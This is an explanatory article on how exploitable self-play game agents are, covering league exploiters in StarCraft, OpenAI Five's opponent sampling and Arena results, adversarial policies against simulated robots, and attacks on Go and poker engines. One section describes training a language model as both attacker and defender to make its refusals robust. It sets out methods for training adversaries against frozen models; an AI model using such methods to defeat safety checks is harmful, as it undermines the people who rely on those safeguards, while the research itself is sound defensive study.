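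After ten days, the gap between the complete systems was even wider. ROA-Star's main agent won at least 44% of its games against every player from its own league and the AlphaStar copy. The copy's main agent won only 1% of its games against its toughest opponent. The 1% figure doesn't measure the strength of DeepMind's AlphaStar, which trained more than four times as fast and for more than four times as long. Both results also cover only existing opponents, so a new exploiter might have done better against either agent.

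Huang and colleagues then tested ROA-Star against people who had time to learn its weaknesses. Three professional players each played it 20 times, in two sessions a week apart, and could study recordings between games. Two chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one player and drew 10–10 with the other two. It was ahead of all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it and tried new strategies.

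None of the players found a strategy that beat ROA-Star consistently, so it seems to have held up fairly well, but its falling win rate suggests that 20 games may not have been enough to find one. All the games used one map and one race. The players also did not face a version trained without exploiters, so the test can't show how much the exploiters contributed.

### Making exploiters cheaper

A faster exploiter should give the main agent more weaknesses to fix in the same amount of time. Bairamian and colleagues tested this in *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game, with a league of one main agent and one main exploiter. Their Minimax Exploiter, which learns partly from the main agent's estimate of how well it is doing, reached a win rate of at least 85% in duels against the current main agent 16 times in 100 hours, compared with 13 times for an ordinary exploiter.

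The faster exploiters also seem to have produced a better main agent. The researchers trained leagues with four kinds of exploiter, then had the best main agent from each league play 1,000 duels against each of the others. The agent trained with Minimax Exploiters won 80% of its duels against the agent trained with ordinary exploiters, and at least 66% against each of the other two.

But more successful exploiters did not always produce a better main agent. In one league, exploiters lost reward every time the opponent hit them. They reached the 85% target more often than ordinary exploiters in a 24-hour test, but their league's main agent lost about two-thirds of its duels against the main agent from the ordinary league. The kind of weakness that exploiters find probably matters as well as the number. These results come from the best run of each league, and the main agents played only one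 another, so they are little evidence of what a new exploiter could do.

### New exploiters against finished agents

The most direct way to test an agent's robustness is to freeze it and train a new exploiter against it. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) did this for agents that had trained against a population of opponents. These opponents were in effect main exploiters that never reset. They all trained to beat the main agent and differed only in their random starting weights.

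One of the games was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a beam. New adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps of training on average to take the lead against agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million steps. They needed almost twice as many against agents that had trained with 80 opponents.

This protection took a lot of computation because every opponent trained for as long as the main agent, so using 80 opponents meant training 81 agents. It was also temporary, because adversaries that kept training eventually outscored the main agents on average. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the extra computation may still be acceptable when the defender can limit how many games an attacker plays, for example by restricting access to an online service.

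The comparison with self-play is less clear over longer training. Some self-play agents were robust anyway, and the average score of the adversaries attacking self-play agents fell after about 20 million steps. By the end of the experiment, self-play agents were doing better against adversaries than population-trained agents were. Czempin and Gleave think the adversaries' training may have become unstable, in which case the self-play agents were not necessarily harder to exploit.

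The other game, Simple Push, needed far fewer opponents. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out from that player's movements. Training with two opponents gave as much protection as training with 16. New adversaries needed at least as much training as the main agent to beat it, and with twice as much they did only slightly better than the opponents it had trained against.

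Czempin and Gleave think this is because Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. If so, the number of opponents an agent needs may depend more on how many strategies a game has than on how complicated it looks. Some visually complex games could then require relatively few opponents, but StarCraft probably isn't one of them.

### A league under the same test

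*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with an AlphaStar-style league in the fighting game Street Fighter II, with both players controlling the same character. Each side of the screen had its own main agent, main exploiter and two league exploiters. The researchers froze the highest-rated agent from each training method and trained new exploiters against it until the exploiters stopped improving. In the table, each pair of figures is for the left and right sides of the screen.

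| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo | New exploiters' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Training against the built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |

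An agent that played perfectly would hold a new exploiter to a 50% win rate, and none of these agents came close. The league did slightly better than training against the built-in opponent, but a new exploiter still beat its agents 94% of the time. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics. The doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) repeats these figures without adding new measurements.

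In these tests, league training made agents much stronger against existing opponents but not much harder for new exploiters to beat. On the left side, the league's best agent was rated 600 Elo points above the best agent from the simplest two-agent method, which implies that it should win 97% of their games. Yet new exploiters beat the league's agent 94% of the time and the other agent 96% of the time, a difference well within the variation between runs. On the right side, the league's agent was slightly easier to exploit.

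The exploiters inside the league were also still finding weaknesses. At one point in training, a main exploiter could beat all past versions of the opposing main agent with high probability. The current main agent had learned to handle nearly every opponent in the league, but that did not prepare it for an exploiter that started training after the main agent was frozen.

These results may not carry over to AlphaStar. Li and colleagues trained their agents on a single server with eight GPUs and had no human games to imitate. With more computing power and human data, their exploiters might have found a wider range of strategies. Still, Vinyals and colleagues did not report training new exploiters against their finished main agents, so AlphaStar's success does not rule out a similar weakness.

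### Varied opponents without exploiters

Variety among opponents can help even when none of them is an exploiter. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones to race one another at up to 22 metres per second. The learner raced against past versions of itself and a fixed pool of pilots from two other training methods. Some of these pilots had trained alone and did not react to other drones, while others had trained in groups of four.

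The groups of four illustrate why variety matters. Pilots that had trained together almost never collided, because each had settled into a different path around the track. But when each pilot raced against copies of itself, the average share of the race flown before a crash fell to about 60%. The pilots had learned to avoid their training partners, but not other drones in general.

Geles and colleagues then simulated 64,000 four-drone races between pilots from different training methods. Pilots trained only against past versions of themselves averaged about 80% race completion, with laps of 5.06 seconds. The league's pilots had the highest completion rate of any method, with laps of 4.96 seconds. Pilots that had learned alone were the fastest, at 4.93 seconds, and took the most first places, but they crashed in most of their races.

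The league's pilots also did well in real races against a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, they finished every time, while the champion completed an average of 53% of the race. When three of the drones raced the champion at once, the drones completed an average of 92% and the champion 58%.

The simulated test probably favoured the league somewhat, because it included pilots from the same two methods that had supplied the league's fixed pool. It also measured safety among racers trying to win or finish, which is different from exploitability. The researchers did not train a pilot to make the league's drones crash, so it is unclear how those drones would perform against one.

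### Attack and defence in language models

A related method trains language models to refuse harmful requests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of a zero-sum game. It earned reward as the attacker for prompts that drew an unsafe answer from a copy of itself and as the defender for answering safely, with a separate model judging the result. They found that the model became safer on standard tests than when trained against a fixed attacker.

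They also proved that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender will give a safe answer to any prompt. As in StarCraft and Street Fighter, it is hard to know whether training has reached one. A standard set of harmful prompts is like the fixed opponents behind an Elo rating. A model can do well on it and still be vulnerable to a new attacker trained against the finished model.

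## How did OpenAI Five reach the top without exploiter agents?

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none in April 2019. OpenAI (2019) described it as the first AI to beat the world champions at an esports game. OpenAI trained a single agent almost entirely without human data, and no other agent was trained to find its weaknesses. People sometimes assume instead that it trained in a league like AlphaStar's. Bairamian and colleagues, for example, credit StarCraft and Dota together with popularising leagues that start from human data.

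### One agent and its past versions

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building called the Ancient in the other team's base. Each player controls one *hero*, a character with special abilities. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called *creeps* also march towards the enemy base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five played a restricted version with 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

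*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes one continuous training run from June 2018 to April 2019. Five copies of the same neural network controlled the five heroes. The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions to guard against forgetting, which OpenAI calls *strategy collapse*.

AlphaStar's league got much of its variety from training agents against different opponents, while OpenAI got some by changing the game itself. Each training game used randomly chosen heroes with slightly different starting strength, speed and gold, and the heroes bought different items. OpenAI (2018) gives some evidence that this kind of variation helped an earlier one-against-one Dota program. A test player was beating the program consistently, but began to lose after the team increased the random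 variation in training. The player had acted as an exploiter, although the program never trained against the player's strategy. This evidence comes from only one player, though. Berner and colleagues also assigned heroes to random parts of the map to break their habit of moving as a group of five, but later found that this made little difference.

OpenAI mostly credits scale. In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, Dota's world championship. The version that beat OG eight months later had used eight times as much computing power and had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself. It won 99.9% of its games against the August version, although OpenAI notes that the comparison favoured the newer agent because the older one had trained on earlier rules.

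OpenAI Five shows that an agent can beat the best human team at a restricted version of Dota without training against exploiters. OpenAI did not train a second version with exploiters, so the result leaves open whether they would have helped.

### How training chose past opponents

Every 10 training iterations, a copy of the current agent joined the pool of past opponents. At that rate, the pool would have held about 22,000 copies by April 2019. Each copy i had a score q_i, and the probability of drawing it for a game against a past version was

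p_i = e^(q_i) / Σ e^(q_j),

where the sum runs over the whole pool. A new copy started with the highest score in the pool. If the current agent lost to a past opponent, the opponent's score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the score fell:

q_i ← q_i − η / (N p_i)

Here N is the number of past opponents and η is a constant that Berner and colleagues set to 0.01. An opponent with an average chance of being drawn has p_i = 1/N, so each defeat lowers its score by 0.01. If an opponent is drawn a hundred times less often, a defeat lowers its score by 1, which cuts its chance of being drawn again by about 63%.

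The larger penalty compensates for how rarely the opponent plays. Let w_i be the current agent's probability of beating opponent i. In any one game against a past version, the expected fall in that opponent's score is the chance of drawing it, times the chance of beating it, times the penalty:

p_i × w_i × η / (N p_i) = η w_i / N

The p_i cancels, so the expected fall in an opponent's score depends on how easily the agent beats it, not on how often they meet. Without the division, a difficult opponent could lose score faster than an easy one just because it played more often. Suppose the agent plays one opponent in 10% of its games and wins half of them, and plays another in 1% of its games and always wins. A fixed penalty would make the first opponent's score fall five times as fast as the second's, but under OpenAI's rule it falls half as fast.

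Like AlphaStar's PFSP, this rule favours difficult opponents. But PFSP uses the agent's current win rates, whereas OpenAI's scores accumulate the effects of past wins. The table shows the difference for three past opponents, assuming equal starting scores and constant win rates. The PFSP column uses the priority (1 − x)². The other columns give the approximate shares under OpenAI's rule after different numbers of games.

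| Agent's win rate | PFSP | OpenAI, at the start | After 300 games | After 1,000 games | After 3,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 33% | 21% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 33% | 32% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 33% | 47% | 75% | 98% |

If win rates stay fixed, PFSP keeps giving each opponent the same share of games, while OpenAI's rule gradually shifts almost all the games to the hardest opponent. In real training, the agent would usually learn to beat that opponent before then, and new copies of the agent would keep joining the pool with the top score.

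OpenAI's rule probably reacts more slowly than PFSP when the agent forgets how to beat an old opponent. PFSP raises that opponent's share as soon as the estimated win rate falls. OpenAI's rule never raises a score, so the opponent regains a larger share only as the others' scores fall. However, OpenAI's rule always leaves each opponent some chance of being selected, while PFSP gives none to an opponent the agent beats in every game.

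OpenAI Five's opponent pool contained only the agent's own past versions. If the pool had included an exploiter, that exploiter would have kept a high score for as long as it kept winning, so the agent would have played against it often.

### Team spirit

A Dota team also has to divide its rewards. OpenAI Five's heroes earned rewards during the game as well as for winning, for example by collecting gold, staying alive and damaging buildings. Berner and colleagues subtracted the other team's average reward, which kept the contest zero-sum between the teams. Within a team, a setting called *team spirit* determined how much the heroes shared. If a hero's own reward is ρ_i, the team's average is ρ̄ and team spirit is τ, the hero receives

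r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. With a team spirit of 0, the first hero keeps all 10 points. At 0.5, it receives 6 and each of the others receives 1. At 1, all five receive 2.

OpenAI ultimately wanted a team spirit of 1, with rewards fully shared, because a hero should be willing to give up gold or even die if that helps the team win. But full sharing makes early learning harder, because each hero's reward then depends heavily on what four unskilled teammates do. This makes it difficult to tell which of the hero's own actions helped. Individual rewards give a hero clearer feedback while it learns to move and fight.

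Berner and colleagues compared several settings in small training runs. Agents trained on purely individual reward learned fastest at the very start, but agents trained at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. At the higher skill levels in this test, 0.5 was fastest. Even those levels were far below that of the version that beat OG, so the test can't show which setting is best for an expert team. The researchers expected 1 to be best for such a team, and raised the setting from 0.3 to 1 during the main run.

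Changing the setting over time may have had side effects. When the team later trained a new agent from scratch, it got worse after it began using the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that a hero drops on death and either team can pick up. When the team banned the item, the agent kept improving. The original agent didn't have this problem, possibly because it encountered the item only after team spirit had reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that when team spirit is lower and heroes keep part of their own rewards, an item that changes hands makes those rewards too erratic to predict.

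### The public as exploiters

OpenAI Five had trained without exploiter agents to find its weaknesses. After the match against OG, OpenAI invited the public to look for them in Arena, an online event where anyone could play against OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April 2019. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its one-against-one program and wanted to know whether they could also beat the full team.

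The agent did not learn during Arena. An OpenAI team member, posting on Reddit as nadipity, relayed a colleague's explanation that the event used a frozen copy and that none of the public games were used for training. Human teams were therefore in much the same position as an adversarial policy, and could reuse any strategy that worked.

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the 7,257 games it played against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. Its 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. Most of these were probably real wins, since people often quit when they were losing or had a poor selection of heroes, but some may have left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, its win rate was 99.0%.

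Humans first beat OpenAI Five after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The site also reports a 24% win rate for the teams that won at least once, which suggests that most of them had not found a reliable way to beat it.

One team apparently had. ONE Esports, a gaming news site, reports that it won ten games in a row with the same strategy:

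- Its players avoided large fights and attacked in different parts of the map, a tactic called *split-pushing*.
- They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before these could reach their base, because Dota's buildings are much harder to destroy when the attackers have no creeps with them.
- They used invisibility to attack buildings and escape.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and destroyed the Ancient quickly once it was exposed. OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

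The streak was probably not luck, since a team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. The reports are less clear about whether other teams could win repeatedly. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) counts three other teams with three wins in a row, but this does not fit the official totals. If one team won ten games, the other 28 winning teams shared 32 victories, so at most two of them can have won three. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* mentions only two teams with streaks of three or more, which the totals allow.

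Other evidence supports this description of the winning strategy. After a match in 2018, PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* had noted that human players could use invisibility to escape the agent. OpenAI already knew about the problem then, and several more months of self-play evidently did not fix it. In the Reddit discussion that nadipity hosted, another team member wrote that OpenAI Five misjudged how well human teams could cope with a five-hero attack because it had only played against itself. Its copies were very good at large coordinated fights. It probably had much less practice against opponents who refused to fight, and an exploiter could have filled that gap.

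Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. This seems fair, since the players who won were mostly very highly ranked. But the public had little time to search. Even if every competitive game had lasted 45 minutes, the total would have been about seven months of play, which OpenAI Five completed in roughly four minutes of training. The 99.4% win rate is also an average over thousands of teams of very different ability, and the one team that won ten games is better evidence of how exploitable the agent was than the thousands that won none.

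### Rerun and the limits of a high win rate

OpenAI changed the network and the game rules more than twenty times during the original run. It then trained a second agent, *Rerun*, from scratch to see how well an agent would do if it trained with the final set-up from the start. Rerun used about a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI Five and beat its final version in over 98% of games. Rerun was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

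An agent can therefore beat the world champions and 99.4% of public challengers while still being far from perfect play. Rerun's 98% win rate against OpenAI Five gives a lower bound on OpenAI Five's exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the teams take each side of the map equally often, the value of the game is 0 and Rerun's average score is 0.96. A best response would score at least as high, so OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.96 out of a possible 1.

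However, Rerun learned through self-play, not as an exploiter, and may have won because it was better at Dota overall. Its results do not show that a weak player could have beaten OpenAI Five with a narrow trick, or how much training a purpose-built exploiter would have needed. Berner and colleagues did not report training one.

*VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon battles, reports that missing test for a different game. It reports freezing the highest-rated agent from each of four training settings, which differed in how many Pokémon teams the agents had to handle. New exploiters that started from a network imitating human play reached a win rate of about 100% against all four agents after 3 million training steps. The project's best agent had won games against a player who had qualified for the Pokémon world championships, but strong human players could also learn to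 beat it after enough games in a row.

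## How is an agent trained to beat one fixed opponent?

An agent can be trained to beat one fixed opponent by freezing the opponent and training the new agent against it. OpenAI Five was never tested this way. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used this method against simulated robots that had learned to wrestle and play football by self-play. Each adversary trained for less than 3% as long as its victim, and some won without ever standing up.

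### The victim becomes part of the environment

When two agents learn at the same time, a move that works today can fail tomorrow because the opponent has changed. Freezing one of them removes this difficulty. Suppose the game is in state s, the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b. The rules of the game then give the probability T(s′ | s, a, b) that the next state is s′. A frozen victim chooses b with a fixed probability π(b | s), so from the adversary's side the probability of reaching s′ is

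P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the victim's possible actions. Nothing on the right-hand side changes during training. The adversary therefore has an ordinary single-agent problem, much like learning a solo video game with odd physics, and any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on it.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this player, paper averages 0.25 points a game, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. Because the opponent is fixed, these averages don't change, so the adversary only has to find the move with the highest one.

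Gleave and colleagues let the attacker play as many games as it needs and observe the victim's actions, but not the victim's weights or its network's internal activity. The attacker can't tamper with the victim's inputs directly, so it can change what the victim observes only by making legal moves in the environment they share. Earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents had mostly added noise to the images an agent sees, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't edit the camera's images.

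Gleave and colleagues argue that assuming a frozen victim matches normal practice in safety-critical systems, where developers validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults. But an exploit that works once against a frozen model will keep working.

### Robots that win lying down

Bansal and colleagues trained the victims in 2018, using self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. This took between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues started each adversary from random weights and rewarded it only at the end of a game, with a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. Each training run lasted 20 million steps and took about eight hours on four processor cores. They ran the training five times for each victim and kept the best adversary. The five runs together used roughly 7% to 15% as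 many steps as the victim's own training.

The table compares the adversaries with normal opponents, meaning the ones Bansal and colleagues had trained.

| Game | Aim | Victims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | The victim runs for a finish line and the opponent blocks it | 1 | Adversary won 86%, normal opponent 47% |
| Kick and Defend | The victim takes a penalty kick and the opponent keeps goal | 3 | Adversary beat the typical victim more often than normal opponents did |
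| Sumo Humans | Stay standing after the other robot has fallen | 3 | Adversary did very well against one victim and worse than normal opponents against two |
| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged robots | 4 | Adversary did poorly |

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position and stayed there. The runner had a clear path to the line but fell over without the two touching. In Kick and Defend, the adversary also never stood up.

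In sumo, lying down loses the match at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The same approach won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims. The sumo result also depends partly on a rule change. Gleave and colleagues counted a game as a loss if a robot fell before its opponent touched it. Bansal and colleagues had counted this as a draw, so the victims may have had less reason to learn to keep their balance when nobody was pushing them.

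### Blinding the victim

An adversary on the ground might still win by blocking the runner. To test this, Gleave and colleagues kept the same adversary but "masked" the runner, so that its network always received the same typical starting position for the opponent instead of its real position.

| Opponent | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
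| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

Masking the opponent from the runner's view made the runner much worse against a normal blocker, but raised its win rate against the adversary to 99%. The adversary's body was just as much of an obstacle to the masked runner, so the adversary must have been winning through what the normal runner saw. The results also form a kind of cycle, in which the adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner does better than the masked one against ordinary opponents, and the masked runner beats the adversary.

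Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behaviour would confuse the victims, which had trained only against opponents that were trying to play properly. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, but 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, where the kicker can apparently miss on its own. In the first two games, then, the adversary needed a particular kind of strange behaviour, which it learned through training.

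Measurements of activity inside the victims' networks support the same conclusion. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a network's activity during games against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how unusual the activity was against other opponents. The adversary caused the most unusual activity, but the random opponent caused activity that was almost as unusual. Since the random opponent almost never won in sumo or You Shall Not Pass, unusual activity can't fully explain the adversary's wins.

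They also suspected that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. A humanoid's joint positions supply 24 of the victim's inputs, while an ant's supply only 15, and the adversaries did much worse with ants. This evidence is suggestive at best, because four-legged robots are presumably harder to topple than two-legged ones, which could also explain the result.

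Self-play had not fixed these flaws because the victims had trained only against similar, earlier robots. Self-play can settle at a local equilibrium, where neither side gains from a small change to its policy, although a very different policy would win easily. A robot that already blocks well would have to become much worse at blocking before it discovered that lying down works. An adversary that starts from random weights does not start near that equilibrium, so it does not have to unlearn blocking first.

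### Letting the victim learn

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the adversary that had beaten it. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. A second version of the runner trained against either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random for each game, and kept most of that skill. The normal blocker beat this version 57% of the time, compared with 48% against the original runner.

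Both retrained versions were still vulnerable to new attacks. When the researchers froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They also beat the original runner, which they had not trained against. Unlike the first adversary, they won by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because the retrained runners seemed to have lost the weakness that let an adversary win by its posture alone. They suggested repeating the process with a growing pool of adversaries, and Czempin and Gleave tested a version of that idea in population experiments published in 2022.

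This retraining was in effect one manual round of AlphaStar's league training. An adversarial policy, like a main exploiter, is trained to beat a particular target. But in the league, the main agent goes on to train against frozen copies of the exploiter, while an adversarial policy's victim improves only if someone retrains it.

### A lower bound on exploitability

The same procedure gives a practical estimate of exploitability in games too large to search. No adversary can score higher than a best response, so if a trained adversary averages u and the value of the game is v, the victim's exploitability is at least u − v. It may be much higher, because training may not have found the best adversary. A successful attack therefore proves that the agent has a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it has none, since the adversary may have been poorly trained.

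Timbers and colleagues built a stronger attacker. It looks ahead before each move, as AlphaZero does, but uses the victim's policy to predict the replies. A neural network, trained on games against the victim, estimates how good the resulting positions are. In games with hidden cards, the attacker also infers which cards the victim is likely to hold from its play so far. This method requires more access to the victim than Gleave and colleagues allowed, because the attacker needs the probability of each of the victim's actions in any situation.

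The first tests of the method used games small enough for an exact answer. Against near-equilibrium players in small versions of the card game Goofspiel and the pursuit game Scotland Yard, it got between 95% and 99.9% of what a best response would. In the larger game of no-limit Texas Hold'em, it beat a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong poker program, by 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than the 750 a player loses by folding every hand. But an older method, which searches only a few moves ahead with a poker-specific rule of thumb, had already won 4,020 against the original Slumbot when researchers restricted the method to passive play in the early betting rounds. Without that restriction, it had won at most 763. Slumbot's measured exploitability therefore varied about fivefold with the older method's settings, and the newer, more sophisticated method won less than a third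 of the older method's best result.

This is a problem for researchers who use Slumbot as a benchmark. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact exploitability for the small bluffing game Liar's Dice, but for no-limit Hold'em it reports results against Slumbot. Beating a very exploitable program shows that an agent is strong, but gives little evidence of how it would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) instead trains new best responses from scratch against saved versions of its agents in games where calculating exact exploitability is impractical.

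### AlphaZero under attack

Timbers and colleagues also attacked their own AlphaZero-style Go agents. They compared an agent trained in the original way with a variant that learned to judge positions by a different method. The original won 23% of its games against the variant, but the attacker won about 20% of its games against the original and 40% against the variant. Timbers and colleagues concluded that the original was less exploitable even though it was weaker.

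That conclusion is stronger than the win rates support. A copy of either agent would win half its games against the original if the two alternated colours, so an attacker that wins only 20% or 40% has not shown that the victim is exploitable. The win rates mostly reflect how far the attacker got in its training, which used an eighth as many learning steps as the original AlphaZero recipe.

A better training schedule made a large difference. The attacker started against a victim that examined one position before each move (one "visit"), then moved on to victims that used 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 visits. This let it win some games and learn from them early in training. Timbers and colleagues put its final win rate at around 90%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, interpret the same results as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without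 search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that the 800-visit version plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

Search probably protects an agent to some extent, but the drop from 90% to 65% may overstate how much. The attacker predicted AlphaZero's replies from its network alone, because running a full search for every predicted reply would have been far too slow. This made the attacker's predictions worse against a victim that did search. Wang and colleagues later beat the Go engine KataGo with a similar attack, even when KataGo searched far more.

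### Liar's Poker and the effect of more training

A bound from one attack is hard to interpret on its own, and running the same attack on successive versions of an agent gives more information. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, did this with Solly, an agent they trained by self-play to play a reduced form of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three hidden digits, each 1, 2 or 3. Players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s", and each must either raise the bid or challenge it. Once everyone else has challenged, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays each opponent one unit if it was wrong.

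The researchers froze Solly at various stages of training and trained a best-response agent against each version. In the three-player game, one best-response agent faced two copies of the frozen Solly. Each best-response agent used a small network and trained for a million steps, while Solly eventually trained on billions of hands.

Against a Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, the best-response agents won about 1 unit a round, out of a possible 2. Against much later versions they won about 0.25, so Solly had become harder for these learners to exploit. Dewey and colleagues call the figures a lower bound on how exploitable Solly was. A learner with layers four times as large did no better, which makes it less likely that the networks were too small, but a different algorithm or longer training could still have won more.

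In the two-player game, former Wall Street traders who had played tens of thousands of hands over decades won 52% of 100 hands against Solly. That is too close to even to show a clear edge. A best-response agent, a small network trained only against Solly, won 56% of 1,000 hands, a small edge but well outside the margin of error.

Not every self-play agent would show the same trend. Dewey and colleagues used an algorithm designed to approach an equilibrium, which it is guaranteed to do with two players but not with three. *Student of Games* (2021) presents a program for games with and without hidden information, and reports that the program became less exploitable with more training and more search in Leduc poker and on a small Scotland Yard map. But it also notes that standard reinforcement learning in self-play has no such guarantee in these games, so more training may make an agent stronger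 without making it harder for an adversary to exploit.

### Searching for bad positions instead

Training a new opponent takes many games, and one opponent usually reveals only one or two weaknesses. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) avoid this training with MADRID, a method that searches for positions an agent handles badly. They tested it on TiZero, an agent that had trained for 45 days to control ten players in a simulated eleven-a-side football match.

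MADRID needs some other players for comparison, and they can be weaker than the victim. Samvelyan and colleagues used 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game. They divided the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and for each cell and each comparison player they kept the worst position found so far. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored position and its comparison player.
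2. Shift the footballers and the ball slightly at random.
3. Play on from there, with the comparison player against TiZero and then with TiZero against itself, and score each result 1 for a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 for neither.
4. Subtract the second score from the first, and keep the new position if the difference is larger than that of the position already in its cell.

The difference estimates *regret*, the amount TiZero loses by not playing as well as possible. It is again a lower bound, apart from random error, because a perfect player would do at least as well as the comparison player. For example, if an old version of TiZero always scores from some position and the final version, playing against itself, never does, the estimated regret there is 1.

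On random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the comparison players. After the search, a weaker player did better than TiZero in about 90% of the stored positions, and in about 70% of cases it scored against TiZero within 128 steps of play (a full match lasts 3,000). The search found bad positions all over the pitch. TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles when it could have moved to a better spot, and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its defenders also struggled against opponents who walked with the ball, because TiZero's players always sprint.

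These percentages are probably a little too high. Samvelyan and colleagues judged each position by the average of four attempts, and the search keeps whichever position scores worst for TiZero, so it will have kept some where TiZero was just unlucky. An own goal is still a mistake, though, even if luck helped the search find it.

A more serious limitation is that MADRID can place the players anywhere. An adversarial policy has to use legal moves to reach a position the victim plays badly, while the victim's moves also affect the game. Some of MADRID's positions may never come up in a real match, so the fact that TiZero plays them badly doesn't show that an opponent could use them to win.

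But MADRID needs much less compute than the attacks on Go agents, which combine reinforcement learning with tree search, and it finds many different mistakes at once. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents it as a way to check an agent that somebody else has trained, when the tester can only watch how it plays. Samvelyan and colleagues proposed, as future work, training TiZero further on the positions they had found.

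## How did weak players beat superhuman Go engines?

Weak players beat superhuman Go engines by leading them into positions that almost never arise in self-play and that the engines misjudge badly. Wang and colleagues found the most damaging kind, in which the engine's stones form a ring, by training an adversary against the engine KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but lost to a novice on the research team. A strong amateur then learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to win without computer help.

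### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group is *dead* if it can't escape capture, even while it is still on the board. Players may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Each player scores points for the area they control, White gets a few extra points for moving second, and the player with more points wins.

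Engines overtook the best humans in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol four games to one, according to Scientific American. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its neural network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, a tree search uses the probabilities to choose which sequences of moves to examine and the estimate to evaluate the resulting positions.

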